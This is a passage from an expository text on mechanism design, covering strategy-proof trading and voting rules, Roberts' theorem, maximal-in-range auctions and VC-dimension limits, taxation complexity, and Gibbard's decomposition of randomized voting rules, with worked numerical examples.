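|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| Two loaves for six bottles | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Four loaves for eight bottles | 6 and 10 | 6 and 2 |

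Trader 2 can like the middle trade least, though trader 1 never can. If a loaf is worth about 2.1 bottles to him however much he has, he likes the large trade best and the middle one least. Suppose the rule lets trader 1 name the largest trade she wants and trader 2 pick any trade up to that size. With her original preference, trader 1 likes the middle trade best and no trade least. If she names the middle trade, he chooses no trade. If she names the large one, he accepts it, and she prefers that to no trade. If the three trades lay on a straight line, the middle one would be two loaves for four bottles, and neither trader could like it least.

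With more traders and goods, Barberà and Jackson also require that the rule treat traders alike and not be bossy, along with some technical conditions. Goods can then be traded only in a finite number of proportions fixed in advance, possibly with limits on the amounts. The number of these proportions can grow only linearly with the number of traders, and the rules remain inefficient even in very large economies. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, derives a similar class of rules from different assumptions, including that each trader can convey all the information the rule uses in a finite list of numbers.

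### What efficiency would require

Barberà and Jackson gave up efficiency because earlier results had shown that few strategy-proof rules are efficient. Bossert and Weymark trace these results to Leonid Hurwicz, who proved in 1972 that with two traders and two goods, no strategy-proof rule can be both efficient and individually rational. Thirty years later, Serizawa extended this to any number of traders and goods.

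Dropping individual rationality helps very little. In another article from 1991, Zhou proved that with two traders, a strategy-proof and efficient rule must have a dictator, who takes everything. With three traders, one such rule has no dictator, but the third trader's report determines which of the other two gets everything, and she always gets nothing.

Zhou conjectured that with three or more people, every strategy-proof and efficient rule has someone who never gets anything. *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* (2002) gives counterexamples with four or more people. To build one with four, we seat three of them in a circle and turn each of their reports into a 0 or a 1. If all three numbers match, the fourth person gets everything. Otherwise, exactly one person with a 1 has a neighbour with a 0 on her left, and the third person in the circle gets everything.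 Whether someone gets everything depends only on the other people's numbers, so nobody has a reason to lie. Each of the four gets everything at some profile, so nobody always gets nothing.

Even this rule leaves three people with nothing each time. Serizawa and Weymark proved in 2003 that when people's preferences can vary widely enough, no strategy-proof and efficient rule can guarantee everyone a fixed minimum, however small. By contrast, the fixed rate of two bottles per loaf never leaves either trader worse off than at the start.

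## What does the range decide when payments are allowed?

Suppose two people must choose between a, b and c, and the outcomes are worth the following amounts of money to them:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Bidder 2 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 55 | 50 |

If the agents may report any ranking and there are no payments, a strategy-proof rule that can reach all three outcomes has a dictator, so in this example it selects the dictator's favorite, which is a or c. With payments, a strategy-proof rule can select b, which has the highest total value.

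The literature on payments calls the participants *bidders* and a strategy-proof rule *truthful*. A bidder's *valuation* is how much money each outcome is worth to her, and she wants to maximize this value minus her payment. This assumption excludes the preferences in the previous section under which someone needs money for a car only if there is no bus. The range still contains only outcomes, not payments.

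### Option sets with prices

When payments are allowed, a bidder's option set is a list of outcomes, each with a single price set by the other bidders' reports. If two of her reports led to the same outcome at different prices, she would do better to submit the one with the lower price, even when the other was true. By the taxation principle, a rule is truthful if it gives every bidder the outcome on her list that maximizes her value minus the price.

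In the example, we can charge each bidder the loss he or she causes the other. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get a, which is worth 40 to him. He gets only 25 from b and nothing from c, so bidder 1's prices are 0 for a, 15 for b and 40 for c. After paying, she gains 15 from b and 10 from c. Bidder 2's prices are 50 for a, 20 for b and 0 for c, so b is his best choice too.

### Roberts' theorem

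In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts described all the truthful rules for bidders who may have any valuation. If the range of such a rule contains at least three outcomes, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and not all zero, and a constant cₓ for each outcome x, such that the rule always selects an outcome in its range that maximises

w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + cₓ.

Such a rule is called an *affine maximiser*. In the example, the outcome is b if the weights are equal and there are no constants. If bidder 2's weight is three times bidder 1's, the outcome is a. If the weights are equal and c has a constant of 10, the outcome is c. A dictatorship is an affine maximiser with no constants and a weight of zero for everyone but the dictator.

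Every affine maximiser is truthful with suitable prices. For a bidder i with a positive weight, let the price of x be

(K − cₓ − the sum of wⱼvⱼ(x) over the other bidders j) / wᵢ,

where K may depend on the others' reports but not on hers. Her value minus this price is the weighted total above, minus K, divided by wᵢ. She therefore wants the rule to maximise the weighted total, and an honest report lets it do so. A bidder with a weight of zero has no influence and pays nothing.

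Dobzinski and Nisan call Roberts' original proof "somewhat 'magical'" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, and Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan give shorter ones in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. The proof begins with a property that Marchant and Mishra call positive association of differences in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*. If the rule selects x, and x then rises in value for every bidder by more than any other outcome does, the rule must still select x. Suppose instead that one bidder's new report changed the outcome from x to y. Then y would be the better purchase for her after the change but not before it. Since her prices have not changed, y must have risen in value for her by at least as much as x, which contradicts the assumption that x rose by more.

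The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. **Compare two outcomes at a time.** Suppose x wins at one profile, and y wins at another where every bidder's preference for x over y is stronger. Take a third profile where the strength of each bidder's preference lies between the two and all other outcomes are worth very little. Compared with the first profile, x has gained on everything else, so x wins. Compared with the second, y has gained on everything else, so y wins too, which is impossible. Apart from borderline cases, whether x can beat y therefore depends only on the list of the bidders' differences in value between them.
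2. **Add the differences.** A bidder's gain from a to b plus her gain from b to c is her gain from a to c. If one list of gains is enough for b to beat a, and another is enough for c to beat b, their sum must be enough for c to beat a. Otherwise we could find a profile where each of the three loses to another and nothing can win.
3. **Find the weights.** The constants measure the head start that some outcomes have over others. After we remove these head starts, the same lists of gains are enough for every pair. Adding two lists that are enough gives another that is enough, and adding two that are not enough gives another that is not. Only a flat boundary can separate two such sets, and the equation of that boundary supplies the weights.

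### Why two outcomes allow more rules

Step 2 needs three outcomes. If the range is only {a, b}, let d₁ and d₂ be the two bidders' gains from b compared with a, which may be negative, and select b whenever

d₁³ + d₂ > 0.

This rule is truthful. If bidder 2 would lose 8 from b, the rule selects b when bidder 1 would gain more than 2, so we can charge her 2 for b and nothing for a. If bidder 1 would gain 3 from b, the rule selects b unless bidder 2 would lose at least 27, so we can charge him 27 for a and nothing for b. Neither bidder's report affects the prices he or she faces. But the boundary between a and b is curved, so no weights and constants can reproduce it.

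We cannot extend the rule to a third outcome by applying the same test to each pair. Suppose a is worth 0 to both bidders, b is worth −1 to bidder 1 and 2 to bidder 2, and c is worth 1 to bidder 1 and −5 to bidder 2. Then b beats a, because −1 + 2 is positive. Going from b to c, bidder 1 gains 2 and bidder 2 loses 7, so c beats b, because 8 − 7 is positive. But a beats c, because 1 − 5 is negative, and this completes a cycle that a weighted sum cannot produce.

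Marchant and Mishra (2015), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, show that under a mild condition on the range, truthful rules for two outcomes maximise a more general function of the valuations than a weighted sum. If values are unbounded and an independence condition replaces the range condition, these rules maximise weighted sums.

The theorem also requires the full set of valuations. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives a rule for two bidders and three outcomes, a, b and c, with all values between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from the total value of a, then selects the outcome with the highest total, with one exception. If bidder 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and bidder 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5, it selects c, even when b has the higher total. The rule is truthful. When bidder 1's preference for c over b is that strong, the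 outcome is c whatever bidder 2 reports. When bidder 2's preference for b over c is that strong, bidder 1 can choose between b and c, with c costing 0.5 more. All three outcomes are reachable, but the rule is not an affine maximiser.

In auctions, valuations are always restricted, because each bidder cares only about what she receives and never minds receiving more. *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) presents truthful auctions for two bidders that come close to the highest total value and are not affine maximisers. Roberts' theorem therefore does not determine what truthful auctions can do, although most of the known ones maximise a total over some range.

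### Optimising over a smaller range

Finding the outcome with the highest total value can take far too much calculation or communication. A *maximal-in-range* rule avoids this by fixing a smaller set of outcomes in advance and always selecting the one with the highest total value. It is an affine maximiser with equal weights and no constants. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced these rules as a way to use *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments*, which charge each bidder the loss she causes the others.

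Suppose two bidders share four identical items, and the rule can only give all four to one bidder or two to each. Bidder 1 values two items at 5 and three or four at 9. Bidder 2 values one item at 4, two or three at 6 and four at 7. The best split gives bidder 1 three items and bidder 2 one, for a total value of 13, but the rule cannot select it. The best split in the range gives each bidder two items, for a total of 11.

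| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2's value for the rest | Bidder 1's price | Her value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Two items | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Four items | 0 | 7 | 2 |

She pays the value bidder 2 could have had without her, which is 7, minus the value he gets. Her profit is her own value minus this price, so it equals the total value of the split minus 7. With any number of bidders, each bidder's profit is the total value of the outcome minus an amount she cannot affect, so she wants the outcome in the range with the highest total value. The rule selects that outcome if she is honest, and lying cannot produce an outcome outside the range.

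VCG payments do not make every method of finding a good outcome truthful. Suppose the rule also considers giving three items to bidder 1, but only if she says that three are worth at least 10 to her. If she is honest, she still gets two items and a profit of 4. If she claims that three are worth 10, she gets three for 7 − 4 = 3, and her profit is 6. VCG payments make her profit highest when the total value is highest, so she gains by lying when honesty would make the rule miss a better outcome. According to *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2014), Nisan and Ronen proved that every truthful auction with VCG payments always achieves the same total value as some maximal-in-range rule.

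### What a missing split costs

With payments, the range limits how much value a rule can guarantee. Suppose two bidders share m identical items, and a maximal-in-range rule never gives k items to bidder 1 and the other m − k to bidder 2. Suppose also that bidder 1 values k or more items at 1 and fewer at 0, while bidder 2 values m − k or more at 1 and fewer at 0. Only the missing split satisfies both bidders, for a total of 2. Every other split is worth at most 1, so the rule obtains at most half the possible value. (If the missing split gives one bidder everything, suppose instead that only that bidder values the items, and only as a complete set. The rule then obtains nothing.) A rule that guarantees more than half must therefore have every split in its range.

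But then the rule always has to find the best split, which takes a lot of communication. Suppose each bidder has a private list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each k from 1 to m − 1. Bidder 1 values k items at 2k plus the kth entry on her list, and bidder 2 values m − k items at 2(m − k) plus the kth entry on his. The split at k is worth 2m plus the two kth entries, so the best total is 2m + 2 exactly when both lists have a one in the same place. Checking whether they do is a standard problem in communication theory that requires a number of bits proportional to m. For a million items, that is roughly a million bits, although twenty bits are enough to write down any number up to a million. Dobzinski and Nisan conclude that no maximal-in-range rule can guarantee more than half of the best total without exponentially more communication than an efficient rule would use.

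With two bidders, a rule can guarantee half of the best possible total value by giving everything to whoever values it more. Dobzinski and Nisan achieve the same guarantee for n bidders. Their rule packs the items into n² equal bundles plus a small remainder, and finds the best way to allocate whole bundles. This is enough because, in the best possible allocation of m items, the bidder who gets the most items gets at least m/n. If she accounts for at least half of the total value, the rule can give her everything. Otherwise, it can give her nothing and round everyone else up to whole bundles. The rounding uses at most n extra bundles, or m/n items, which her share is large enough to cover.

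A missing split does less harm if two batches of items are never worth more together than separately, a property called *subadditivity*. In the example, each bidder would then value any smaller batch at 1 and a large enough one at 2. The missing split would be worth 4 and the others at most 3, so the limit would rise from a half to three quarters.

These limits apply to maximal-in-range rules, not to every truthful rule. Dobzinski and Nisan cite a result of Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan that for two bidders, if the rule must always hand out all the items, only maximal-in-range rules are both truthful and reasonably good. Whether the result requires handing out all the items was left open. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) uses a theorem of this kind that requires a range of at least three outcomes, and deals separately with "tiny-range" rules, which have at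 most two.

### Shattered sets of items

In a *combinatorial auction* the items differ, and a bidder may have a separate value for every set of them. With two bidders and m items, there are 2ᵐ ways to hand out all the items. Leaving one allocation out of the range no longer loses half the value, because another allocation that differs by one item may be nearly as good. But a rule that always comes close to the best total must still have a very large range.

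*VC v. VCG* (Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2009) shows this by counting. Suppose the rule always hands out all m items. Choose a target allocation by tossing a coin to assign each item to one of two bidders, and let each bidder value her target items at 1 each and the others at 0. The target is worth m, and any other allocation is worth the number of items on which it matches the target. A fixed allocation matches a random target on about half of the items. With 1,000 items, the chance that it matches on at least 600 is less than one in a billion. A rule that guarantees 60% of the best total therefore needs more than a billion allocations in its range, and the number needed grows exponentially with m.

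A range this large must *shatter* some fairly large set of items, meaning that every way of dividing those items between the bidders occurs somewhere in the range. For example, suppose there are three items and the range contains the four allocations that give bidder 1 either none or two of them. Of the first two items, bidder 1 can get neither, both, only the first or only the second, so the range shatters this pair. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, any five of the eight possible allocations shatter some pair, and an exponentially large range shatters a set whose size is some fixed power of m. The size of the largest shattered set is called the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of the range.

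If the bidders care only about shattered items, a maximal-in-range rule has to find the best of all possible divisions of those items. This problem is hard even when each bidder's value for a set is the sum of its items' values, up to a cap, so a fast maximal-in-range rule would solve a hard problem quickly. The lemma shows that shattered items exist but not how to find them, so the result assumes that small circuits cannot solve such problems, even with a separate circuit for each input size.

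Under this assumption, no quick maximal-in-range rule for two such bidders can guarantee more than half of the best total if it must hand out every item. For rules that may keep some items back, Mossel and colleagues proved only a limit of three quarters, but they conjectured that the true limit is a half. An algorithm that ignores incentives can get as close to the best total as we like. If bidders may have any subadditive valuation and the rule must hand out every item, all truthful rules are maximal-in-range, so the limit of a half applies to every quick truthful rule.

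With many bidders, the range must shatter a large set of items among a large group of bidders. Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf (2014), in *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension*, proved a version of the lemma that guarantees this. Results for these auctions usually state how many times larger the best total can be than the rule's total, so a factor of 2 means that the rule guarantees half the best total. Giving everything to the bidder who values it most achieves a factor of at most m. They showed that efficient maximal-in-range rules can do hardly any better, even when each bidder wants only one particular set. Other truthful rules do better for those bidders, so the limit comes from the maximal-in-range method, not from truthfulness.

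Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, worked out almost exactly what maximal-in-range rules can achieve. If we divide 1,000 items into ten chunks and never split a chunk, each bidder has to report on only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Their rule uses many different divisions, chosen so that for any small set of items, some division puts each item in that set in a different chunk. The range therefore shatters every small set of items. With m items, this gives an approximation factor of about m/log m using communication polynomial in m. No maximal-in-range rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

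For *submodular* valuations, where an item adds less value the more a bidder already has, the best factor for these rules lies between about √m/log m and √(m/log m). The earlier lower limit, about the cube root of m, came from finding a fully shattered set. Qiu and Weinberg raised it by requiring a weaker condition on the range than full shattering.

### Counting menus

*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) counts price lists instead of outcomes to cover truthful rules that are not maximal-in-range. A rule's *taxation complexity* is the number of bits needed to specify which price list a bidder faces, among all the lists the other bidders' reports could produce. With 1,024 possible lists, it is 10. If bidders may have any valuation under which more items are never worse, a truthful rule's taxation complexity is at most the number of bits the bidders must exchange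 to carry out the rule.

The proof is short if we allow one extra bit of communication and assume every set of items has a finite price. Suppose the bidders carry out the rule by exchanging messages, and bidder 1 then sends the extra bit, which is 1 if her profit is positive and 0 otherwise. For each price list L, consider a version of bidder 1 who values every set at its price on L. When she faces L, her profit is zero, so she sends a 0.

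Suppose two different lists, L and L′, led to identical conversations when each was offered to its own version of bidder 1. If we swapped the two versions, everyone would still see and send the same messages, so the last bit would still be 0. But some set has different prices on the two lists, say a higher one on L. The bidder who values it at its price on L can buy it for less from L′, so her profit is positive and she sends a 1, which is a contradiction. Different lists therefore produce different conversations. With C bits plus the last one, there are at most 2^(C+1) conversations, and so at most that many lists.

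The proof requires that a bidder's valuation can match any price list. This condition can fail for *gross substitutes*, valuations under which raising the price of one item never makes a bidder want less of another. For two such bidders, an efficient protocol can find the best allocation and the VCG payments, even though specifying one of the possible price lists takes exponentially many bits.

To prove that no efficient truthful rule can guarantee a given share of the best total, it is therefore enough to show that any truthful rule with this guarantee needs too many price lists. This approach first worked for two bidders with *XOS* valuations, where a set is worth the highest of several sums of item values. Efficient algorithms can guarantee 3/4 of the best total without regard to incentives, but efficient truthful rules cannot guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240. The proof relied on a shortcut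 that works only for two bidders.

*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) uses taxation complexity directly to study three bidders, each of whom either has a subadditive valuation or wants one particular set. Without exponential communication, truthful rules can guarantee at most about 0.366 of the best possible total value, while algorithms that need not be truthful can guarantee half.

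The number 0.366 comes from a dilemma in setting one price. Suppose two subadditive bidders could get a total value of c from the items, but finding an allocation worth more than c/2 would take too much communication. A third bidder wants only the set S, and the other two bidders' reports determine the price p of S. The rule cannot determine whether the items outside S are worth c or almost nothing to the first two bidders.

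- If S is worth slightly more than p to the third bidder, she buys it. The other items may be almost worthless, so the total may be only about p when c was possible.
- If S is worth slightly less than p, she does not buy it. The other two then get c/2, when c + p may have been possible.

A high price reduces the loss in the first case and increases it in the second. The best compromise is p ≈ 0.366c, which guarantees a share of 0.366 in both cases.

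### The gap in 2026

When bidders exchange only a polynomial number of bits, algorithms that ignore incentives achieve an approximation factor of about √m for general valuations, 2 for subadditive ones and 1.58 for XOS ones. The best deterministic truthful rules achieve m/log m for general valuations and √(m/log m) for both subadditive and XOS ones. These rules are all maximal-in-range, and Qiu and Weinberg report that no efficient deterministic truthful rule has beaten the best maximal-in-range rule known at the time. Some researchers conjecture that none can, but nobody has proved it.

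Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, found that the three-bidder result extends to a number of bidders that grows like log m, but not to much larger numbers. With enough bidders of the same two kinds, even algorithms that ignore incentives cannot guarantee a share of the best total much above 1/3, which is less than 0.366.

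In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, Qiu (2026) proved much larger gaps for a stricter requirement. In an auction with several rounds, "truthful" usually means that honesty is best as long as the other bidders' messages fit some valuation. A *dominant-strategy* auction must make honesty best even if their messages fit none. For example, a rival might respond gently to one opening message and aggressively to another, only to influence what the first bidder says. For gross substitutes, efficient truthful auctions can find the best allocation, but efficient dominant-strategy auctions cannot approximate it within any constant factor.

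The known limits for auctions with many bidders therefore depend on which rules they cover. Each entry below gives a factor that efficient deterministic rules cannot beat, up to a constant:

| Rules covered | General valuations | Submodular valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal-in-range | m/log m | √m/log m |
| Truthful, but may ask only what a given set is worth | m/log m | √(m/log m) |
| Truthful, with limited computing time | m/log m | √(m/log m) |
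| Dominant-strategy | m/log m | (m/log m)^(1/7) |
| All truthful rules | Nothing beyond the limit for other algorithms | Nothing beyond the limit for other algorithms |

The third row relies on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, and the fourth assumes that the auction never pays bidders or leaves them worse off than if they had stayed away. For general valuations, the chunking rule achieves m/log m and meets all four of these extra conditions. Qiu points out that under any one of them, no rule can beat it by more than a constant factor. If none of them is imposed, a deterministic truthful rule might still match the best algorithms.

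Choosing a truthful rule at random closes most of the gap for XOS bidders. Rubinstein and Singla (*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, 2026) achieve a factor of order log log m, down from (log log m)² in 2021. Their auction sometimes sells all the items together and sometimes prices each item separately. When items are priced separately, bidders arrive in random order and buy what they like best from what is left. This kind of sale is not maximal-in-range, because an item goes to the first bidder willing to pay for it, even if a later bidder values it more.

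## What happens when a rule selects lotteries or sets?

A rule can select a lottery, which picks the outcome at random, or a set of outcomes, which leaves the final choice for later. With three outcomes there are seven non-empty sets and infinitely many lotteries, so the range can be much larger than when a rule selects a single outcome. But voters cannot rank lotteries or sets in every possible order. For example, someone who prefers a to b also prefers a to a coin toss between a and b. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not apply directly, and some new strategy-proof rules are possible.

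### Comparing lotteries

A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability, and the usual assumption is that voters want the highest *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three voters use plurality voting with ties broken by lot, and report abc, bca and cab. Each outcome then wins with probability 1/3. If voter 1 votes for b instead of a, b wins for certain. Whether she gains depends on her utilities, as an example from Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, shows:

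| Voter 1's utilities from a, b and c | Expected utility if honest | Utility if she votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 2 |

All three versions of voter 1 have the ranking abc, so a rule that uses only rankings treats them identically. Such a rule is strategy-proof if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit her true ranking.

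This means an honest report must give her the highest available chance of her favourite, the highest available chance of one of her top two, and so on down her ranking. If a lie gave her a better chance of one of her top two, she would gain from it whenever she valued those two almost equally and everything else at almost nothing.

### Gibbard's decomposition

Two simple lottery rules are strategy-proof. One draws a ballot at random and selects its top outcome. The other draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. Tossing a coin to decide which of these rules to use is also strategy-proof.

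Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategy-proof rule based on strict rankings is a random mixture, with fixed probabilities, of strategy-proof rules that are each *unilateral* or *duple*. A rule is unilateral if only one voter's report affects the lottery, and duple if its range contains at most two outcomes. The random-pair rule can elect any outcome, but each of the votes it might hold can elect only two.

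Suppose three voters use the coin-toss rule, voter 2 reports bca and voter 3 reports cba. Voter 1's option set now consists of lotteries:

| Voter 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| acb | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| bac or bca | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| cab or cba | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If her true ranking is abc, an honest report gives her a 1/6 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of a or b, and no other report improves either chance. Reporting bac instead moves 1/6 of the probability from a to b, entirely through the random ballot. Reporting acb moves 1/6 from b to c, entirely through the vote between b and c.

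In the proof, a voter swaps two neighbouring outcomes, x and y, in her ranking. For any other outcome z, the same outcomes rank above z before and after the swap. Their total chance cannot change, because otherwise she would sometimes gain by submitting one of the two rankings when the other was true. For the same reason, their total chance together with z cannot change, so z keeps its own chance. The swap can therefore only move probability from the outcome she lowers to the one she raises.

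If another voter swaps a different pair, at least one of x and y, say y, is outside that pair. The second swap never affects y's chance, so it cannot affect how much the first voter's swap adds to that chance. That amount therefore depends only on her own ranking and on how the others rank x against y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two parts. The part that depends on her own ranking leads to a unilateral rule, and the part that depends on the others leads to a vote between x and y.

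The theorem gives another proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule involves no chance, every rule in its mixture must always select the same outcome as that rule, so the rule itself is unilateral or duple.

### Random dictatorship

When everyone ranks a first, the random-pair rule with three outcomes draws the pair b and c a third of the time, so a loses. If a unanimous favourite must win for certain, every rule in the mixture must select it. A rule that can only select a or b cannot do this when everyone ranks c first, so with three or more outcomes the mixture contains no duple rules. A unilateral rule depends only on one voter's report, so if it selects her favourite when everyone shares it, it selects her favourite whatever the others report.

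This leaves only *random dictatorship*, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the dictator. Drawing a ballot from a hat gives every voter the same probability. This method ignores compromises, although it seems to reconcile fairness with strategy-proofness. In *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which has no chance of winning.

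With two voters, random dictatorship can select a lottery that both like less than getting one alternative for sure. Suppose one voter's utilities from a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.9 and 1. Tossing a coin between a and c gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, while b would give each 0.9. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof rule can always avoid selecting such lotteries only if a single voter is the dictator with probability 1.

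Without the requirement about unanimous favourites, the choice between the two kinds of rule depends on the designer's aim. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) compares two ways of scoring an outcome. The best strategy-proof rules are mixtures of dictatorships if the score depends on how many voters rank the outcome first, and mixtures of majority votes between two outcomes if it depends on how few rank it last.

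Restricting the domain can allow strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorship. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, study an odd number of voters and only those profiles that have a *Condorcet winner*, an outcome that beats every other in a majority vote. The strategy-proof rules under which every outcome can win for certain are the mixtures of dictatorships with the rule that selects the Condorcet winner. If the domain is enlarged, random dictatorships are the only such rules, provided that voters can still move between its profiles in small enough steps.

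The decomposition also fails when voters' rankings contain ties. In Gibbard's example, voter 2 chooses among voter 1's joint favourites. This rule is strategy-proof and involves no chance, but it is neither unilateral nor duple. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl 2015) shows that no extension of the random ballot to rankings with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient. A lottery is efficient here if no other lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody under all utilities that fit the rankings.

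### When voters report utilities

Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper from 1980 that random dictatorships are still the only strategy-proof rules when voters report utilities instead of rankings, if there are at least three outcomes and a unanimous favourite must win for certain. This holds even though utilities, unlike rankings, show how much voters like a compromise.

Gibbard's argument about neighbouring outcomes no longer works, since changing the utility of one outcome could affect the chances of all of them. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof than Hylland's, which starts with two voters. Give each voter's favourite a utility of 1 and her worst outcome 0. Suppose voter 1 likes a best, and voter 2 likes b best but values a at 0.99. By claiming that a is her favourite, voter 2 could get it for certain. Her honest lottery must therefore be worth at least 0.99 to her, which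 leaves almost no probability for outcomes she likes much less. As her utility from a approaches 1, the chance of any third outcome falls to zero. The proof then shows that the chances of the two favourites approach the same fixed split for every pair of favourites, and that the rule must use this split at every other profile too. (One step wrongly exchanged two limits, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, supplied a new argument for it.)

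The proof relies on utilities arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose instead that voters can report only multiples of 1/4. Two voters choosing among three outcomes could then use the following rule. If they share a favourite, it wins for certain. If their favourites differ, each favourite has a 50% chance, unless both voters rank the remaining outcome second and value it at 1/2 or more. In that case, the remaining outcome has a 20% chance and each favourite has a 40% chance.

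A voter comes closest to gaining from a lie when her utilities from a, c and b are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the other voter likes b best and a second. If she is honest, a and b each have a 50% chance, so her expected utility is 0.5. If she claims that c is her favourite and a a close second, she gets c with probability 0.4 and a with probability 0.2, so her expected utility is still 0.5. If a utility of 0.8 were permitted, a voter who valued c that much would gain by lying. Dutta and colleagues prove that as the permitted utilities become more finely spaced, the lotteries at each profile can only converge to those of a random dictatorship.

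If a unanimous favourite need not win, reported utilities allow new rules. For example, voter 1 could choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. Suppose she ranks the alternatives abc, with utility 1 for a and 0 for c. She chooses b if its utility is 0.6 and the coin toss if it is 0.4, so the outcome depends on more than her ranking. The voters could also hold a majority vote between these two lotteries. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, by van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, calls a rule "unilateral" if one voter picks from a fixed menu of lotteries, and "duple" if all voters decide between two fixed lotteries. Under some further conditions, mixtures of such rules are strategy-proof, even mixtures of infinitely many.

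When the number of possible reports is finite, a complete description exists. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) shows that if every player always has a dominant strategy in such a game form, it is again a mixture of unilateral and duple parts. The majority vote between b and the coin toss fits this pattern, because we can toss the coin first and then use the same votes to decide between b and whichever of a and c the coin picks. With infinitely many possible reports, the full list of strategy-proof rules is still unknown. Van der Stel and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule must be a mixture of unilateral rules if its lottery responds smoothly enough to changes in utilities.

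### Protecting only some voters

Lederer keeps ranked ballots but requires only that voters with certain utilities cannot gain by lying. This weaker requirement allows rules that rely less on chance than random dictatorship does. Under random dictatorship, even if 999 of 1,000 voters agree on a favourite, the remaining voter may be drawn and impose an outcome that all the others rank last.

One of Lederer's rules selects an outcome for certain if at most k voters rank something else first. Otherwise, it draws a ballot at random and selects that ballot's first choice. Suppose k is 1 and there are five voters. Three rank x first, one ranks z first, and the fifth prefers y to x and x to z. The fifth voter can make x win for certain by ranking it first, whereas an honest vote would lead to a random draw that z could win.

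| Her utilities from y, x and z | Expected utility if honest | Utility if she votes for x |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 10, 6, 0 | 5.6 | 6 |

In general, the rule is safe for voters whose gap between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and last. If k is 10, few voters are likely to meet this condition.

A second rule selects the outcome that more than half of the voters rank first, if there is one. Otherwise, it gives an equal chance to every outcome that somebody ranks first. This rule is safe for voters who value their second choice no more than the average of all the outcomes. With three outcomes, that is the same condition as for the first rule with k = 1, but the second rule avoids chance much more often. Lederer shows that no rule can do much better if it uses only how many voters put each outcome in each place.

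The Condorcet winner is harder to guarantee. Suppose the utility gap between first and second choices is the same for every voter, as is the gap between second and third choices, and the reports are abc, bca and cab. Each voter can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top, so the lottery must be worth at least as much to her as her second choice. Since each outcome is first, second and last once, this is possible for all three voters only if the average of the best and worst utilities is at least the utility of the second choice. Lederer uses another cycle, with five voters, to show that this average also cannot exceed the utility of the second choice, since otherwise some voter would gain by creating the cycle.

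With three outcomes, the second-highest utility is also the second-lowest, so the middle outcome's utility must be exactly the average of the other two. With this spacing, the rule that selects the Condorcet winner, or an equal lottery if there is none, is strategy-proof. With four or more outcomes, the two conditions contradict each other, so except in some very small electorates, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner, even if only one spacing of utilities is allowed.

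A rule must also rely on chance when voters may barely distinguish their top two outcomes. Suppose the gap between a voter's first and second choices may be only a twentieth of the gap between her second and third. If the rule never selects an outcome when everyone prefers another, it cannot guarantee more than a 70% chance to an outcome that 60% of voters rank first.

### Comparing sets

A committee might select a shortlist and leave the final choice to somebody else. Whether its members can gain by lying depends on how they compare shortlists. Suppose the shortlist contains the alternative each voter names as her favourite. Voter 1's utilities from a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0. Of the other two voters, one votes for a and the other for c. If voter 1 votes honestly for a, the shortlist is {a, c}. If she votes for b, it is {a, b, c}.

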